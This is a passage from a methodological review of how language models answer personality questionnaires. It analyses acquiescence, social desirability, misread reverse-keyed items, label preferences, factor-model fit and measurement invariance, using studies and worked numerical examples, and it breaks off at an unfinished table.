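A researcher can also leave out the personas and treat each run of a model as a respondent. If each item is asked in a separate conversation, each answer is an independent draw from that item's fixed probabilities. Nothing connects the third answer to "Start conversations" with the third answer to "Have little to say", so combining them as "respondent 3" is arbitrary. Because the answers are independent, trait variance and style variance are both zero, and all the variation between runs is noise.

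The forward and reverse means are uncorrelated in such data, so the style-share formula gives (1 + 0)/2, or 50 percent. A researcher might wrongly conclude that trait and bias contribute equally, when neither varies.

Runs become meaningful units if the items share a conversation, because a chance answer early on can influence the rest. Sühr and colleagues created differences between runs on purpose, since their models barely varied without personas. They set the first answer to one of the five options and asked the remaining 59 questions in the same conversation. Any trait that a factor model finds in these data is largely an effect of that first answer.

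### Individuality in 74.9 million word ratings

Differences between models need not be a trait or a bias. Kriegmair and Wulff separated a third kind with a crossed random-effects model. "Crossed" means that every model rates every word, and "random effects" means that the method treats the effects of words and models as draws from distributions and estimates their variances. In words, the equation introduced earlier is

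rating = overall average + word effect + model offset + model-by-word interaction + noise

A model that rates most words much as the others do but finds "thunder" unusually exciting has a large interaction for that word.

The ten open models had between 14 and 235 billion parameters. Each of the five ratings per word came from a new conversation at temperature 1. Kriegmair and Wulff fitted the equation separately for each of the 14 qualities. On average, the word effect accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance and the interaction for 16.9 percent. Model offsets and noise together accounted for the rest, about half.

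The interaction reached 22.6 percent for how exciting a word is and averaged 14.3 percent across the five senses. Model offsets were substantial for morality.

#### Why one rating per word is not enough

With one rating per model and word, the interaction and the noise are impossible to separate. Repeated ratings separate them because the noise changes from one rating to the next and the interaction does not. Two invented cases show the difference:

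| | Mostly noise | Mostly interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction variance | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Noise variance | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unexplained variance with one rating | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Variance among one model's five ratings of a word | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unexplained variance of the five-rating averages | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The cases look identical with single ratings. With sets of five ratings, the spread within each set gives the noise variance, and the variance of the set averages includes the interaction variance plus a fifth of the noise variance.

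Studies that don't repeat measurements can't separate noise from a model's particular reading of a text. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts. Differences between providers accounted for 33.4 percent of the variance, and noise and the models' particular readings of individual texts together accounted for another 32.2 percent. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across benchmarks and languages, omits the three-way interaction between model, benchmark and language because it can't be separated from noise either.

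At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so all the remaining variation is interaction between model and item. Meyer and colleagues therefore treat as noise the same kind of quantity that Kriegmair and Wulff call individuality. A personality trait would also be part of the interaction, because it raises a model's answers to some items and lowers them on others. On a questionnaire with balanced keying, only the directional bias would appear as the model's offset.

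The style share of 81 to 90 percent leaves out item quirks, so it can be larger than the share of single-item differences between models that bias causes. For example, if a panel of models has a bias variance of 0.4, a trait variance of 0.1 and an item-quirk variance of 0.5, the style share is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80 percent, but bias causes only 40 percent of the variance between models on a single item.

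People also have many such quirks. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analysed repeated human answers after subtracting each item's average. About 55 percent of the remaining variance came from stable reactions to particular items, about 6 percent from a person's general tendency to answer high or low, and 39 percent from noise. Models playing these people recovered only about a tenth of the stable reactions.

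#### Could the interaction be something else?

To rule out chance, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated 100 data sets without an interaction for each quality and fitted the full equation to them. The interaction explained less than 0.033 percent of the variance in these simulations, compared with at least 4.8 percent in the real data. But with about 5.4 million ratings per quality, almost any systematic difference would pass this test, whatever its cause.

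One possible cause is the wording of the prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, notes that a model's reaction to a particular prompt is the same in every run. Agreement between runs therefore supports conclusions only about that model with that prompt. Kriegmair and Wulff used one wording for each rating task, so some of the 16.9 percent might disappear with another wording.

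Extreme responding is another possible cause. The offset moves all of a model's ratings by the same amount, so it captures directional bias. A model that prefers the ends of the scale instead rates high words too high and low words too low. No single offset can represent that, so the equation assigns it to the interaction. If model j stretches the shared word effects τ_i by a factor s_j, with an average factor of 1, its deviation is

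(s_j − 1) × τ_i

and the interaction variance that results is the variance of s_j times the variance of the word effects.

Factors with a standard deviation of 0.3 would contribute 0.09 × 32.1, or about 3 of the 16.9 percentage points. To produce all 16.9 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.73, with some models using a range several times as wide as others. Stretching would also cause the most interaction where word effects are largest, but the interaction is smallest in the ratings of how positive or negative a word is, where word effects dominate.

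The test that predicts a model's deviations on one quality from deviations on the other 13 supports this conclusion. A model's own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as other models' deviations, depending on the model. The ratios were only 1.16 to 1.49 with the original ratings, which also contain the word effects all models share.

If models differed only in how much they stretch the scale, their deviations would all be multiples of the same word effects, so any model's deviations would predict any other's about equally well and the ratio would be close to 1. The ratios therefore indicate something more specific than stretching, although models that bend the scale in different ways could still contribute to them. The differences need not resemble a personality, because a model that takes "crane" to mean the bird, while the others take it to mean the machine, will also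 deviate consistently across sound, touch and excitement.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

Across default models, forward and reverse means correlate positively, at +0.61 to +0.81, which indicates that bias dominates. The August persona audit seems to show the opposite. Its 37 models have an average acquiescence shift of only +0.24 human standard deviations, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlate negatively in all 31 models they checked. The correlation averaged −0.52 and was weakest for GPT-5.4-mini, at −0.08. For the average correlation, the formula gives a style share of 24 percent, and even that is probably too high, because single items are noisier than averages.

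Both findings can be true of the same data. In this invented example, two models each play three people on a five-point scale. Model A adds 0.8 to every answer and model B subtracts 0.8:

| Trait level of the persona | A, forward | A, reverse | B, forward | B, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

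The forward and reverse answers correlate at −1 within each model, where the trait seems to explain all the variation, but at +1 across the two models' averages, where bias seems to explain it. Researchers can ignore the constant bias when they compare simulated groups within one model, except where answers reach the end of the scale. They need to account for it when they compare models with each other or with people.

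Moving from models to personas removes the model's constant bias from the variance and adds trait variance from the persona text. Suchecki and Florès's results suggest that the added variance is large. Together, these changes are enough to reverse the sign of the correlation, even if the model's bias stays the same.

However, they don't explain everything. The August audit gives an acquiescence shift for each of its 37 models, and these shifts have a standard deviation of 0.39 human standard deviations. So even when each model counts as one respondent, the models in the audit differ less in directional bias than people do. (Averaging over 100 personas removes some noise from the models' figures, but probably not enough to explain the gap.) The models that Meyer and colleagues tested varied much more in bias than people do, so something else must have reduced the bias in the audit.

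Better models are a plausible reason for the difference. Meyer and colleagues tested mostly open models with at most 70 billion parameters, while the audit used mainly large, recent models. Experiments by Sühr and colleagues also suggest that personas help only if the model is good enough. With the same personas and each item in a fresh conversation, GPT-4 partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not. Capability alone probably doesn't reverse the sign of the correlation, though, because the forward and reverse means of the ten proprietary models still correlated positively without personas.

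There is less evidence that putting all the items in one prompt matters. A model that can see its earlier answers might try to stay consistent with them, which would make it disagree with reversed items. Meyer and colleagues tested something close to this by leaving earlier items visible. As another sign of directional bias, they found that among 29 scales and tasks, those with more reverse-keyed items had less consistent answers after recoding, with a correlation of −0.95. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten prompting conditions, including those with visible earlier items. However, they tested open models without personas.

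Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė varied the presentation with personas. For five models and 30 profiles, they split the questionnaire into 12 prompts, one for each subscale. The average effect size of the change in scores ranged from 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with about 0.16 expected from rerunning the same prompt in such a small sample. Presentation clearly affects the answers, but we cannot tell from the change in scores whether trait or bias changed. Each prompt also still contained several items.

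The audit's existing data could narrow this down. In one condition, the models received no profile and answered all 68 items as a generic Lithuanian employee. A researcher could average each model's answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, then correlate the two averages across the 37 models. A positive correlation would mean that bias still dominates the differences between models without profiles, even with recent models and a single prompt. A negative correlation would suggest that bias no longer dominates because of either the recent models or the single prompt, and asking the same models one item at a time would show which.

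## What can be mistaken for style

The random intercept picks up anything that moves raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in the same direction, whether or not it is a habit of agreeing. Suppose some cause raises a respondent's forward mean by f and the reverse mean by r, where a negative number means a decrease. By the earlier formulas, the estimates then change as follows:

change in bias = (f + r) / 2

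change in trait = (f − r) / 2

Acquiescence raises both means equally, so all of it goes into the bias estimate. Other causes produce different combinations of f and r, so looking at the two means separately can often distinguish them.

### Making a good impression

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of. Someone who wants to look conscientious will agree more with "Pay attention to details" and less with "Shirk my duties". If the mean of the forward-keyed items rises by 0.5 and the mean of the reverse-keyed items falls by 0.5, the bias estimate stays the same and the trait estimate rises by 0.5. The random intercept captures none of the effect, and the respondent seems more conscientious. For neuroticism the signs are opposite, because the flattering answer is to disagree with the forward-keyed items.

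The effect cancels out of the bias only if both kinds of item are equally flattering or unflattering, and they often aren't. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 100 personality statements from 1 to 9. "Respect others" got a 9 and "Cut others to pieces" a 1, but "Don't talk a lot" got 4.98, almost exactly neutral. On a separate list of adjectives, the two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

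The study's final questionnaire has twelve extraversion statements. The five forward-keyed statements average 2.7 points above neutral, and the seven reverse-keyed statements average 1.8 points below. If the pressure to look good is proportional to these distances, the bias estimate will rise by about a fifth as much as the trait estimate, and a small part of social desirability will look like a tendency to agree.

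#### Honest answers and flattering ones

Okada and colleagues measured social desirability by asking for it. They gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 50 personas with known personality profiles. Each persona rated 60 statements on a seven-point scale under two instructions, once to answer as honestly as possible and once to make a really good impression. The researchers estimated trait scores with a graded response model that has no variable for style, so any move towards flattering answers appears as a change in the trait. Their effect size for each model and trait is

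d = average change in trait score / standard deviation of the change across personas

with the sign flipped for neuroticism. The change went in the flattering direction for all nine models on all five traits, and all 45 effects were significant at the 1 percent level. For most models the average effect was above 0.5, the level above which Okada and colleagues advise against using a format.

These effect sizes measure how consistent the change was, not how large. An instruction that raises every persona's score by about 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a d of 3, while one that raises scores by 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9, has a d of 1. *Probable but Not Valid* shows that the size of the change and its effect size can rank models differently. When the researchers changed the education level in employee profiles, the median decision model's answers moved less than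 the median generative model's (0.22 versus 0.32 human standard deviations), but its paired effect size was larger (1.06 versus 0.68).

Okada and colleagues then tested a format that makes flattery harder. They arranged the 60 statements in 30 pairs, each with two statements about different traits that are almost equally desirable. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". The model indicates which statement describes the persona better and by how much. In the scoring model, each statement has a utility that depends on the trait, and the answer depends on

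(utility of right statement − utility of left statement) / √2

The format also removes acquiescence, because a habit of agreeing would add the same amount to both utilities and cancel out. A preference for the left or right side would not cancel out, so the researchers randomized which option appeared on each side.

With pairs, only 4 of the 45 effects remained significant. The estimated profiles also matched the assigned ones less well, although most correlations stayed at 0.5 or higher. The pairs yield only 30 answers, compared with 60 from the ratings, and the smaller amount of data could explain part of both changes.

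#### Is the honest condition honest?

The experiment measures how much further models go when asked to flatter. It can't show how much flattery the honest answers already contain, and asking for honesty may not remove it. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tried prompts of this kind on simulated survey participants. Two made the desirability bias of GPT-4.1-mini slightly worse, while one reduced it in two Llama models. The paper suggests, but does not test, that a request for sincerity makes a model more aware that someone is evaluating it.

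*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that varied the number of personality items in each prompt, without asking for flattering answers. When GPT-4 was given 20 items per prompt instead of one, its scores moved towards the desirable ends of the five traits by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Given five items, most of the models could identify that they came from a personality test.

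Salecha and colleagues also rewrote the questionnaire in two versions, one with all items forward-keyed and one with all items reverse-keyed. The change was 1.15 standard deviations in the first and 0.54 in the second, so they conclude that acquiescence cannot fully explain it. Acquiescence may not even explain the difference between the versions. If it did, the change in the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should lie between the two values, because agreement would partly cancel. It was 1.22. The negations in the reversed version may instead have weakened the effect by making the items harder to read.

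If a questionnaire measures several traits, a researcher can model social desirability with its own latent variables. Kam and colleagues' twin study used one for all favourable items and one for all unfavourable items, whatever the trait, plus a random intercept for acquiescence. The model with all three fitted best. Reactions to favourable and unfavourable items were partly heritable, while acquiescence was not, which is further reason to model social desirability and acquiescence separately.

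### Reading reversed items the wrong way round

A respondent who overlooks the "not" in a reverse-keyed item answers it as if it were forward-keyed. Suppose this happens on a share p of the reverse-keyed items. The forward mean does not change, and the estimates become

trait = m + (1 − p)(θ − m)

bias = b + p(θ − m)

When a respondent misreads reverse-keyed items, part of the trait is estimated as bias. Suppose a respondent has a trait level of 4 on a five-point scale and no habit of agreeing, but misreads half of the reverse-keyed items. The trait estimate is then 3.5 and the bias estimate 0.5. With a trait level of 2, the estimates would be 2.5 and −0.5. A friendly and calm respondent who misreads items would thus seem to have a habit of agreeing on the agreeableness scale and of disagreeing on the neuroticism scale, whereas real acquiescence would shift answers in the same direction on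 both.

Microsoft-Decision-1, one of the decision models in *Probable but Not Valid*, is a clear case. Its acquiescence shift of +2.68 human standard deviations is the average of two very different numbers:

| | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 |
| Kev 4B | +0.18 | +2.95 |
| Jev 1.13 | +1.10 | +0.92 |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 |

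(The unit is the standard deviation of people's acquiescence index. It is small because attitudes largely cancel out in the index, which is partly why the numbers are so big.)

Solar Decide Flash agrees more than people do with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as an acquiescent respondent would. Microsoft-Decision-1 agrees slightly less than people do with forward-keyed items and far more with reverse-keyed ones. On the reverse-keyed item "I usually resist new ideas", its average answer was 3.86, while the employees averaged 1.86. If the model had completely misread the item as forward-keyed, its average would have been about 4.14, the employees' average after recoding. Its actual average is 88 percent of the way from 1.86 to 4.14. A preference for the middle of the scale could not alone explain an average above 3.

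Microsoft-Decision-1 was also the only model whose answers to reverse-keyed items resembled people's answers to the opposite statements more than people's answers to the items themselves. Twelve of the fourteen decision models spread their probabilities more widely on reverse-keyed items than on the others, but Microsoft-Decision-1's spread was almost the same on both. A researcher who checked only the model's uncertainty would therefore have missed the misreading.

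Such extreme misreading seems to be rare. In the August audit of 37 generative models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the models reproduced people's answers only slightly less well for reverse-keyed items than for forward-keyed ones. Item length made no difference. But negation still causes errors in other tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models the same logical questions with different negations, such as "incorrect" and "not correct". Some models' accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between wordings with the same meaning.

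Most of the evidence is against misreading as the explanation for the large style share that Meyer and colleagues found. Misreading would fit one feature of their data, because it pulls trait estimates towards the midpoint, where the models cluster. But their correlations barely changed when they left out the negated reverse-keyed items. An impulsivity questionnaire in the study has only one explicit negation in 30 items, so overlooked negations can hardly matter there. Each model's bias also kept a stable direction, especially within a single questionnaire, whereas misreading by models with friendly and calm profiles should make their bias change sign between agreeableness and neuroticism.

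Subtler errors are still possible. A model could fail to connect a reverse-keyed item such as "Keep in the background" with low extraversion, even though the item contains no negation.

### A favourite word or number

A model may also be biased toward a particular answer label, such as the number 4. It will then choose 4 for both "Start conversations" and "Have little to say", which looks exactly like a tendency to agree. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change what the label means.

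*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) varied what "yes" and "no" meant in questions about legal texts. Five models answered the questions in English, German and Polish, across nine tasks. A neutral question might ask whether a contract clause is valid or void. Other versions asked whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, and whether the model *disagrees* that it is valid. In the last version, "no" means that the clause is valid.

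Braun concludes that in English the models prefer the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The only exception was Llama-3.3-70B in the "disagree" version. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

The published counts do not support this conclusion, because the comparison for the "disagree" version uses the wrong baseline. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the neutral English questions, it chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,915 times and the second 479 times. If the wording made no difference, it would have said "no" to the "disagree" questions 2,915 times, but it did so 1,390 times. Braun compares 1,390 with 479 and reports an increase of 190 percent, but compared with 2,915 it is a decrease of 52 percent.

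The "agree" and "disagree" questions work like a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item, so the same arithmetic applies. If the two shares of "no" answers add up to 100 percent, the model has no preference for either word. Half of any excess over 100 is a preference for "no", and half of any shortfall is a preference for "yes":

| English questions | "No" to "agree" | "No" to "disagree" | Preference for "no" |
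|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 41% | −13 points |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 58% | 22% | −10 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 25% | 47% | −14 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 8% | −15 points |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | +1 point |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no preference. All five reject the first option more often when a question proposes it than when it is one of two choices. GPT-4o, for example, rejected it in 37 percent of the neutral questions, 58 percent of the "agree" questions and 57 percent of the "disagree" questions. The formulas would count this tendency to judge the proposal negatively as trait.

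*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models judge whether texts were positive or negative. In one condition they answered with the meaningless letters K and L. In the others they answered "yes" or "no", and which word meant a positive judgment varied by condition. The models leaned towards negative judgments even with the letters, and had a separate preference for the word "no".

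Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to say "no" to factual questions when they lack the knowledge to answer. Offering "I don't know" as an option generally reduced this tendency, while step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it. A model that cannot tell whether a personality item applies to it may likewise reject the item, which would look like a habit of disagreeing.

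Most of the 29 models that Hasan and colleagues tested favoured one answer regardless of the logic, but some favoured "yes" and others "no", so models in general do not share a preference for "no". To keep such models from scoring well by luck, the researchers measured accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct, and used the lower figure, which is zero for a model that always gives the same answer. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance.

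#### Turning the scale round

On a rating scale, the equivalent test is to reverse the meaning of the numbers, so that 1 stands for "Very Accurate" and 5 for "Very Inaccurate". A respondent who likes to agree will now choose low numbers, and a respondent who likes high numbers will now disagree. Write a for the preference for agreeing and n for the preference for high numbers. After converting all answers so that higher means more agreement, the bias estimates are

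standard scale: a + n

reversed scale: a − n

Half the sum of the biases on the standard and reversed scales is the preference for agreeing (a), and half their difference is the preference for high numbers (n). A model with a bias of 0.8 on the standard scale and −0.6 on the reversed one would have a = 0.1 and n = 0.7, so it would hardly be acquiescent.

When Meyer and colleagues reversed the scale for the open models, questionnaires with more reverse-keyed items still had less consistent answers. A preference for agreeing and a preference for certain numbers both predict this result, because each moves forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in the same direction as each other on either version of the scale. The result shows that the directional bias is not limited to one layout, but it does not show which preference causes it. Comparing each model's bias on the two scales would distinguish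 them, and the data for that comparison already exist.

Meyer and colleagues also propose reversing the scale for only half the items of a questionnaire, which nobody had tried. A preference for high numbers would then raise agreement on one half and lower it on the other. Researchers could use this to separate a number preference from the trait without writing reversed statements.

Some of the directional bias cannot be a tendency to agree, because it also appears in tasks with no statement to agree with. In one of the risk tasks, a respondent chooses between lotteries labelled A and B. The riskier lottery is sometimes A and sometimes B, so a respondent who likes risk will switch letters, unlike one who just likes the letter B. The models' answers in such tasks also became inconsistent when the design was balanced.

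### Where the directional bias comes from

Meyer and colleagues argue against several possible causes without claiming to know the actual one. One is sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to tell users what they want to hear. If training had taught all models to please, they should all lean towards agreeing, but some lean towards disagreeing. Another is social desirability, but differences between models in this would count mostly as trait rather than style.

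The argument from two directions rules out a habit that all models share equally, but each developer's training could still push its own models in a particular direction. The opposite leanings of the Claude and OpenAI models in the August audit fit this explanation. Meyer and colleagues tested only models that had been trained as assistants. Testing the same models before that training would show whether the bias was already there.

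Models may also differ in how readily they claim inner experiences, since denying all feelings can look like a habit of disagreeing, and claiming them like a habit of agreeing. This can't be the full explanation, because lottery questions aren't about feelings. The effect should also be strongest for neuroticism, but the correlation between forward and reverse means was higher for extraversion and openness.

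The influence of earlier answers on later ones can also look like a response style. In the August audit, which put all items in one prompt, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė noticed that a model would choose a number early, such as 4 for positive statements, and reuse it for later items with similar wording. Meyer and colleagues avoided this in their main results by asking each item in a new chat.

#### Is it stable enough to be a style?

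Acquiescence in people counts as a style partly because it persists for years. Repeating the questionnaire would not test the stability of a language model's bias at temperature zero, so a model's bias should count as stable only if it persists when the items or the format change.

Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within an inventory. It was also more stable across questionnaires, or across behavioural tasks, than between the two types of measure. On their measure of bias, the models' average was 0.30 for personality and 0.51 for risk, compared with 0.09 overall for the average person. They suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests than about risk tasks.

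Within one questionnaire, the bias qualifies as a response style because it persists across items about different traits, but calling it a general style of the model would be an overstatement. There is no reason to expect a tendency to agree with statements to carry over to choices between lotteries, so the lower stability there may only mean that "directional bias" covers several different preferences. A model could have a stable tendency to agree with statements and a stable but unrelated tendency to choose the option labeled B.

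The table lists the pattern that each cause predicts for a respondent who is above the midpoint on a desirable trait:

| Cause | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Effect on the estimates | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Up | Up | More bias | Keeps its direction when the scale is reversed |
| Preference for high numbers | Up | Up | More bias | Changes direction when the scale is reversed |
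| Social desirability | Up | Down | More trait | Shrinks with pairs of equally desirable statements |
| Misreading reverse-keyed items | Same | Up | More bias, less trait | Changes direction when the trait is low |
| Preference for the midpoint | Down | Up | Less trait | Few endpoint answers |
| Denying inner experience | Down | Down | Negative bias | Limited to items about feelings and thoughts |
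| Reusing an earlier answer | Towards that answer | Towards that answer | Bias in either direction | Disappears when each item has its own chat |

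## Do the human models fit?

A response-style model predicts how answers to different items vary together across respondents. The model fits if the data come close enough to those predictions. Several studies have run factor analyses on language models' questionnaire answers, but nearly all did not model response style.

### What a fit statistic measures

The software first searches for parameter values that bring the predicted covariances as close as possible to the observed ones. If it finds no solution, the model has failed to converge. Sometimes it finds an improper solution, with a negative variance or a correlation above 1. In either case, the estimates are meaningless.

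If the model converges, a statistic called χ² expresses the remaining disagreement. For a correct model, χ² is on average equal to the degrees of freedom (df), the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. The three usual fit indices are based on the excess, χ² − df:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

TLI = 1 − ((χ² − df) / df) / ((χ²₀ − df₀) / df₀)

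N is the number of respondents, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which all items are uncorrelated. The RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. The CFI is the share of the baseline's misfit that the model removes, and the TLI is similar but penalizes extra parameters. Sühr and colleagues use common strict cut-offs, requiring a CFI and TLI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06. Many researchers accept looser cut-offs of 0.90 for the CFI and TLI and 0.08 for the RMSEA.

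*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini simulate 322 British people answering 15 questionnaire items about noticing climate change. The questionnaire's four-factor model had a χ² of 355 with 84 degrees of freedom, which gives an RMSEA of √(271 / (84 × 321)) = 0.100. The CFI was 0.827, which is poor and means that the model removed 83 percent of the baseline model's misfit.

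A model can fit well and still be wrong. If respondents differ only in how much they agree with everything, their raw answers all rise and fall together, and a one-trait model with free loadings fits perfectly. The only sign of the problem is that the reverse-keyed items have loadings with the wrong sign. Better fit after adding a style factor does not prove that there is a response style either, because careless reading produced the same improvement in simulations by Nieto and colleagues.

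Bad fit does not show that there is no style, either, because the misfit may come from another part of the model, such as two items with nearly the same wording. Like the style share, these fit indices also do not detect any habit that all respondents share equally.

### Steps of invariance

To compare language models with people, a researcher also needs measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, defines it as

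F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

In words, among respondents with the same trait level y, the distribution of the answers X does not depend on the group g. A language model and a person who are equally extraverted should be equally likely to choose each answer.

Researchers test this in steps. They fit the model to both groups at once and require more and more parameters to be equal:

| Step | What is equal in both groups | What researchers may then compare |
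|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | No scores yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Variances of the traits |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Residual | Also the error variances | Ordinary scale scores |

A common rule accepts a step if the CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. When answers fall into a few ordered categories, the thresholds between categories replace the intercepts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until the model passes the step for intercepts or thresholds.

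Directional bias mainly affects the scalar step. If language models rate their agreement with every item half a point higher than people do, all their raw intercepts will be half a point higher. On a balanced scale, a higher trait level would raise the forward-keyed answers and lower the reverse-keyed ones, so no difference in the trait can explain the shift, and scalar invariance fails. On a scale with only forward-keyed items of similar strength, a higher average trait level can explain the shift, so scalar invariance holds despite the bias.

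### An acquiescence factor that never converged

Sühr and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have tried to fit an acquiescence factor to language models' questionnaire answers. Their paper appeared at a conference in November 2025, but the language models they tested are from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 filled in the BFI-2, a 60-item personality inventory, as 100 personas. Each persona consisted of a few short statements about things like diet, job and hobbies. The BFI-2 has twelve items for each of five traits, and each trait has three facets of four items. For extraversion, the facets are sociability, assertiveness and energy level. The researchers fitted a single factor to each trait, then three facets, then three facets with an added acquiescence factor. The table gives averages over the five traits:

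| | Alpha | CFI, one factor | RMSEA, one factor | CFI, three facets | Facets plus acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, earlier items visible | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.55 | No solution |
| GPT-4, fresh conversations | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.50 | No solution |
| GPT-3.5, earlier items visible | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.39 | No solution |
| GPT-3.5, fresh conversations | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.39 | No solution |
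| Llama 2, earlier items visible | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.61 | No solution |
| Llama 2, fresh conversations | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.46 | No solution |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.90 | Acceptable or nearly so |

A one-factor model fits GPT-4's responses about as poorly as it fits people's. With three facets, the CFI rises to 0.90 for people but falls to 0.55 or less for GPT-4.

Much of that difference probably comes from the way the researchers set up the model. Their code forces the three facets to be uncorrelated, as if sociable personas were no more energetic than others. Alpha, the usual reliability statistic, could then never exceed 0.82. Of the 66 pairs among twelve items, 48 combine items from different facets, and all of those correlations would be zero. Even if the other 18 pairs correlated perfectly, the average correlation r would be 18/66 = 0.27, and

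alpha = 12r / (1 + 11r) = 0.82

This model, which treats the facets as uncorrelated, could not fit either GPT-4's answers or people's answers well, because alpha was at least 0.90 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for people. The human CFI of 0.90 from the questionnaire's original publication was therefore almost certainly obtained with correlated facets.

The code also leaves the acquiescence factor's loadings free, whereas a random-intercept model gives style the same loading on every item. Because the facets can't correlate, the acquiescence factor is the only part of the model that can connect sociability with energy level, so it would have to represent both extraversion and agreeing. The model has 36 parameters per trait, compared with 28 for correlated facets plus a random intercept. Its failure to converge is therefore weak evidence about whether a proper random intercept would have fitted.

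#### Difficult data

Even a better model might have fit these data poorly. One hundred respondents is a small sample for estimating the 1,770 correlations among 60 items. GPT-3.5 also gave the same answer to one agreeableness item for all 100 personas, so the researchers had to drop the item. If two items always get the same answer as each other, they correlate at 1, and the usual estimation method fails. Near-duplicate items may explain Llama 2's extremely high RMSEA of 0.65.

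Sühr and colleagues also scored any invalid reply as a 3, which mixes failures to answer with neutral answers. Finally, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items almost the same way in fresh conversations. If the trait loads positively on all the raw answers, its loadings resemble those of the response style, and the software cannot separate the two.

High alphas are no evidence against any of this, because alpha depends only on how strongly the items correlate on average. Suppose a scale has six forward-keyed and six reverse-keyed items, and after recoding the correlations are 0.90 within each set but only 0.15 between items from different sets. The average correlation is then 0.49 and alpha is 0.92, the same as GPT-4's, but a single factor would fit very badly.

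### How well do people fit?

People's answers often miss the cut-offs for model fit too. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) therefore calls factor analysis "both trivial and irrelevant" as a measure of how well a language model simulates personality. It argues that nobody should expect simulated people to fit more consistently than different human populations do.

That is a good argument against judging language models by absolute cut-offs, but it doesn't make their scores comparable with people's. Comparing two countries' averages is unsafe if the questionnaire works differently in each, and the same applies to comparing people with models. A low CFI is also a less serious failure than having no solution.

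*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* reports both kinds of failure. It compares 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo on the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits with ten items each. The model fitted to the human data had a CFI of 0.75 and an RMSEA of 0.07. For GPT-3.5, the solution contained correlations above 1. For GPT-4, the model did not converge. GPT-4-Turbo gave some items the same answer in every run, which made the analysis impossible. None of the latent variable models included a style factor.

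The researchers then used the data to determine which items belong together. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. Acquiescence alone does not easily explain this factor, because a habit of agreeing should affect the forward-keyed items as well. The models may instead have handled reversed statements differently from run to run, or the answers to forward-keyed items may have been too close to the end of the scale to vary much.

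The runs had no personas and differed only by chance and temperature, so even a perfectly stable personality would have left no trait variance for factor analysis to detect. The paper acknowledges that its analysis depends on treating a model as a population.

### Good fit from simulated people

Cipriani and colleagues obtained much better results in three of their four studies. Each compared about 300 real people with a similar number of simulated ones. The first two used existing questionnaires. For the other two, the researchers developed new questionnaires from GPT-4o-mini's answers and only then gave them to people. The table shows the CFI at each step of invariance:

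| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Residual |
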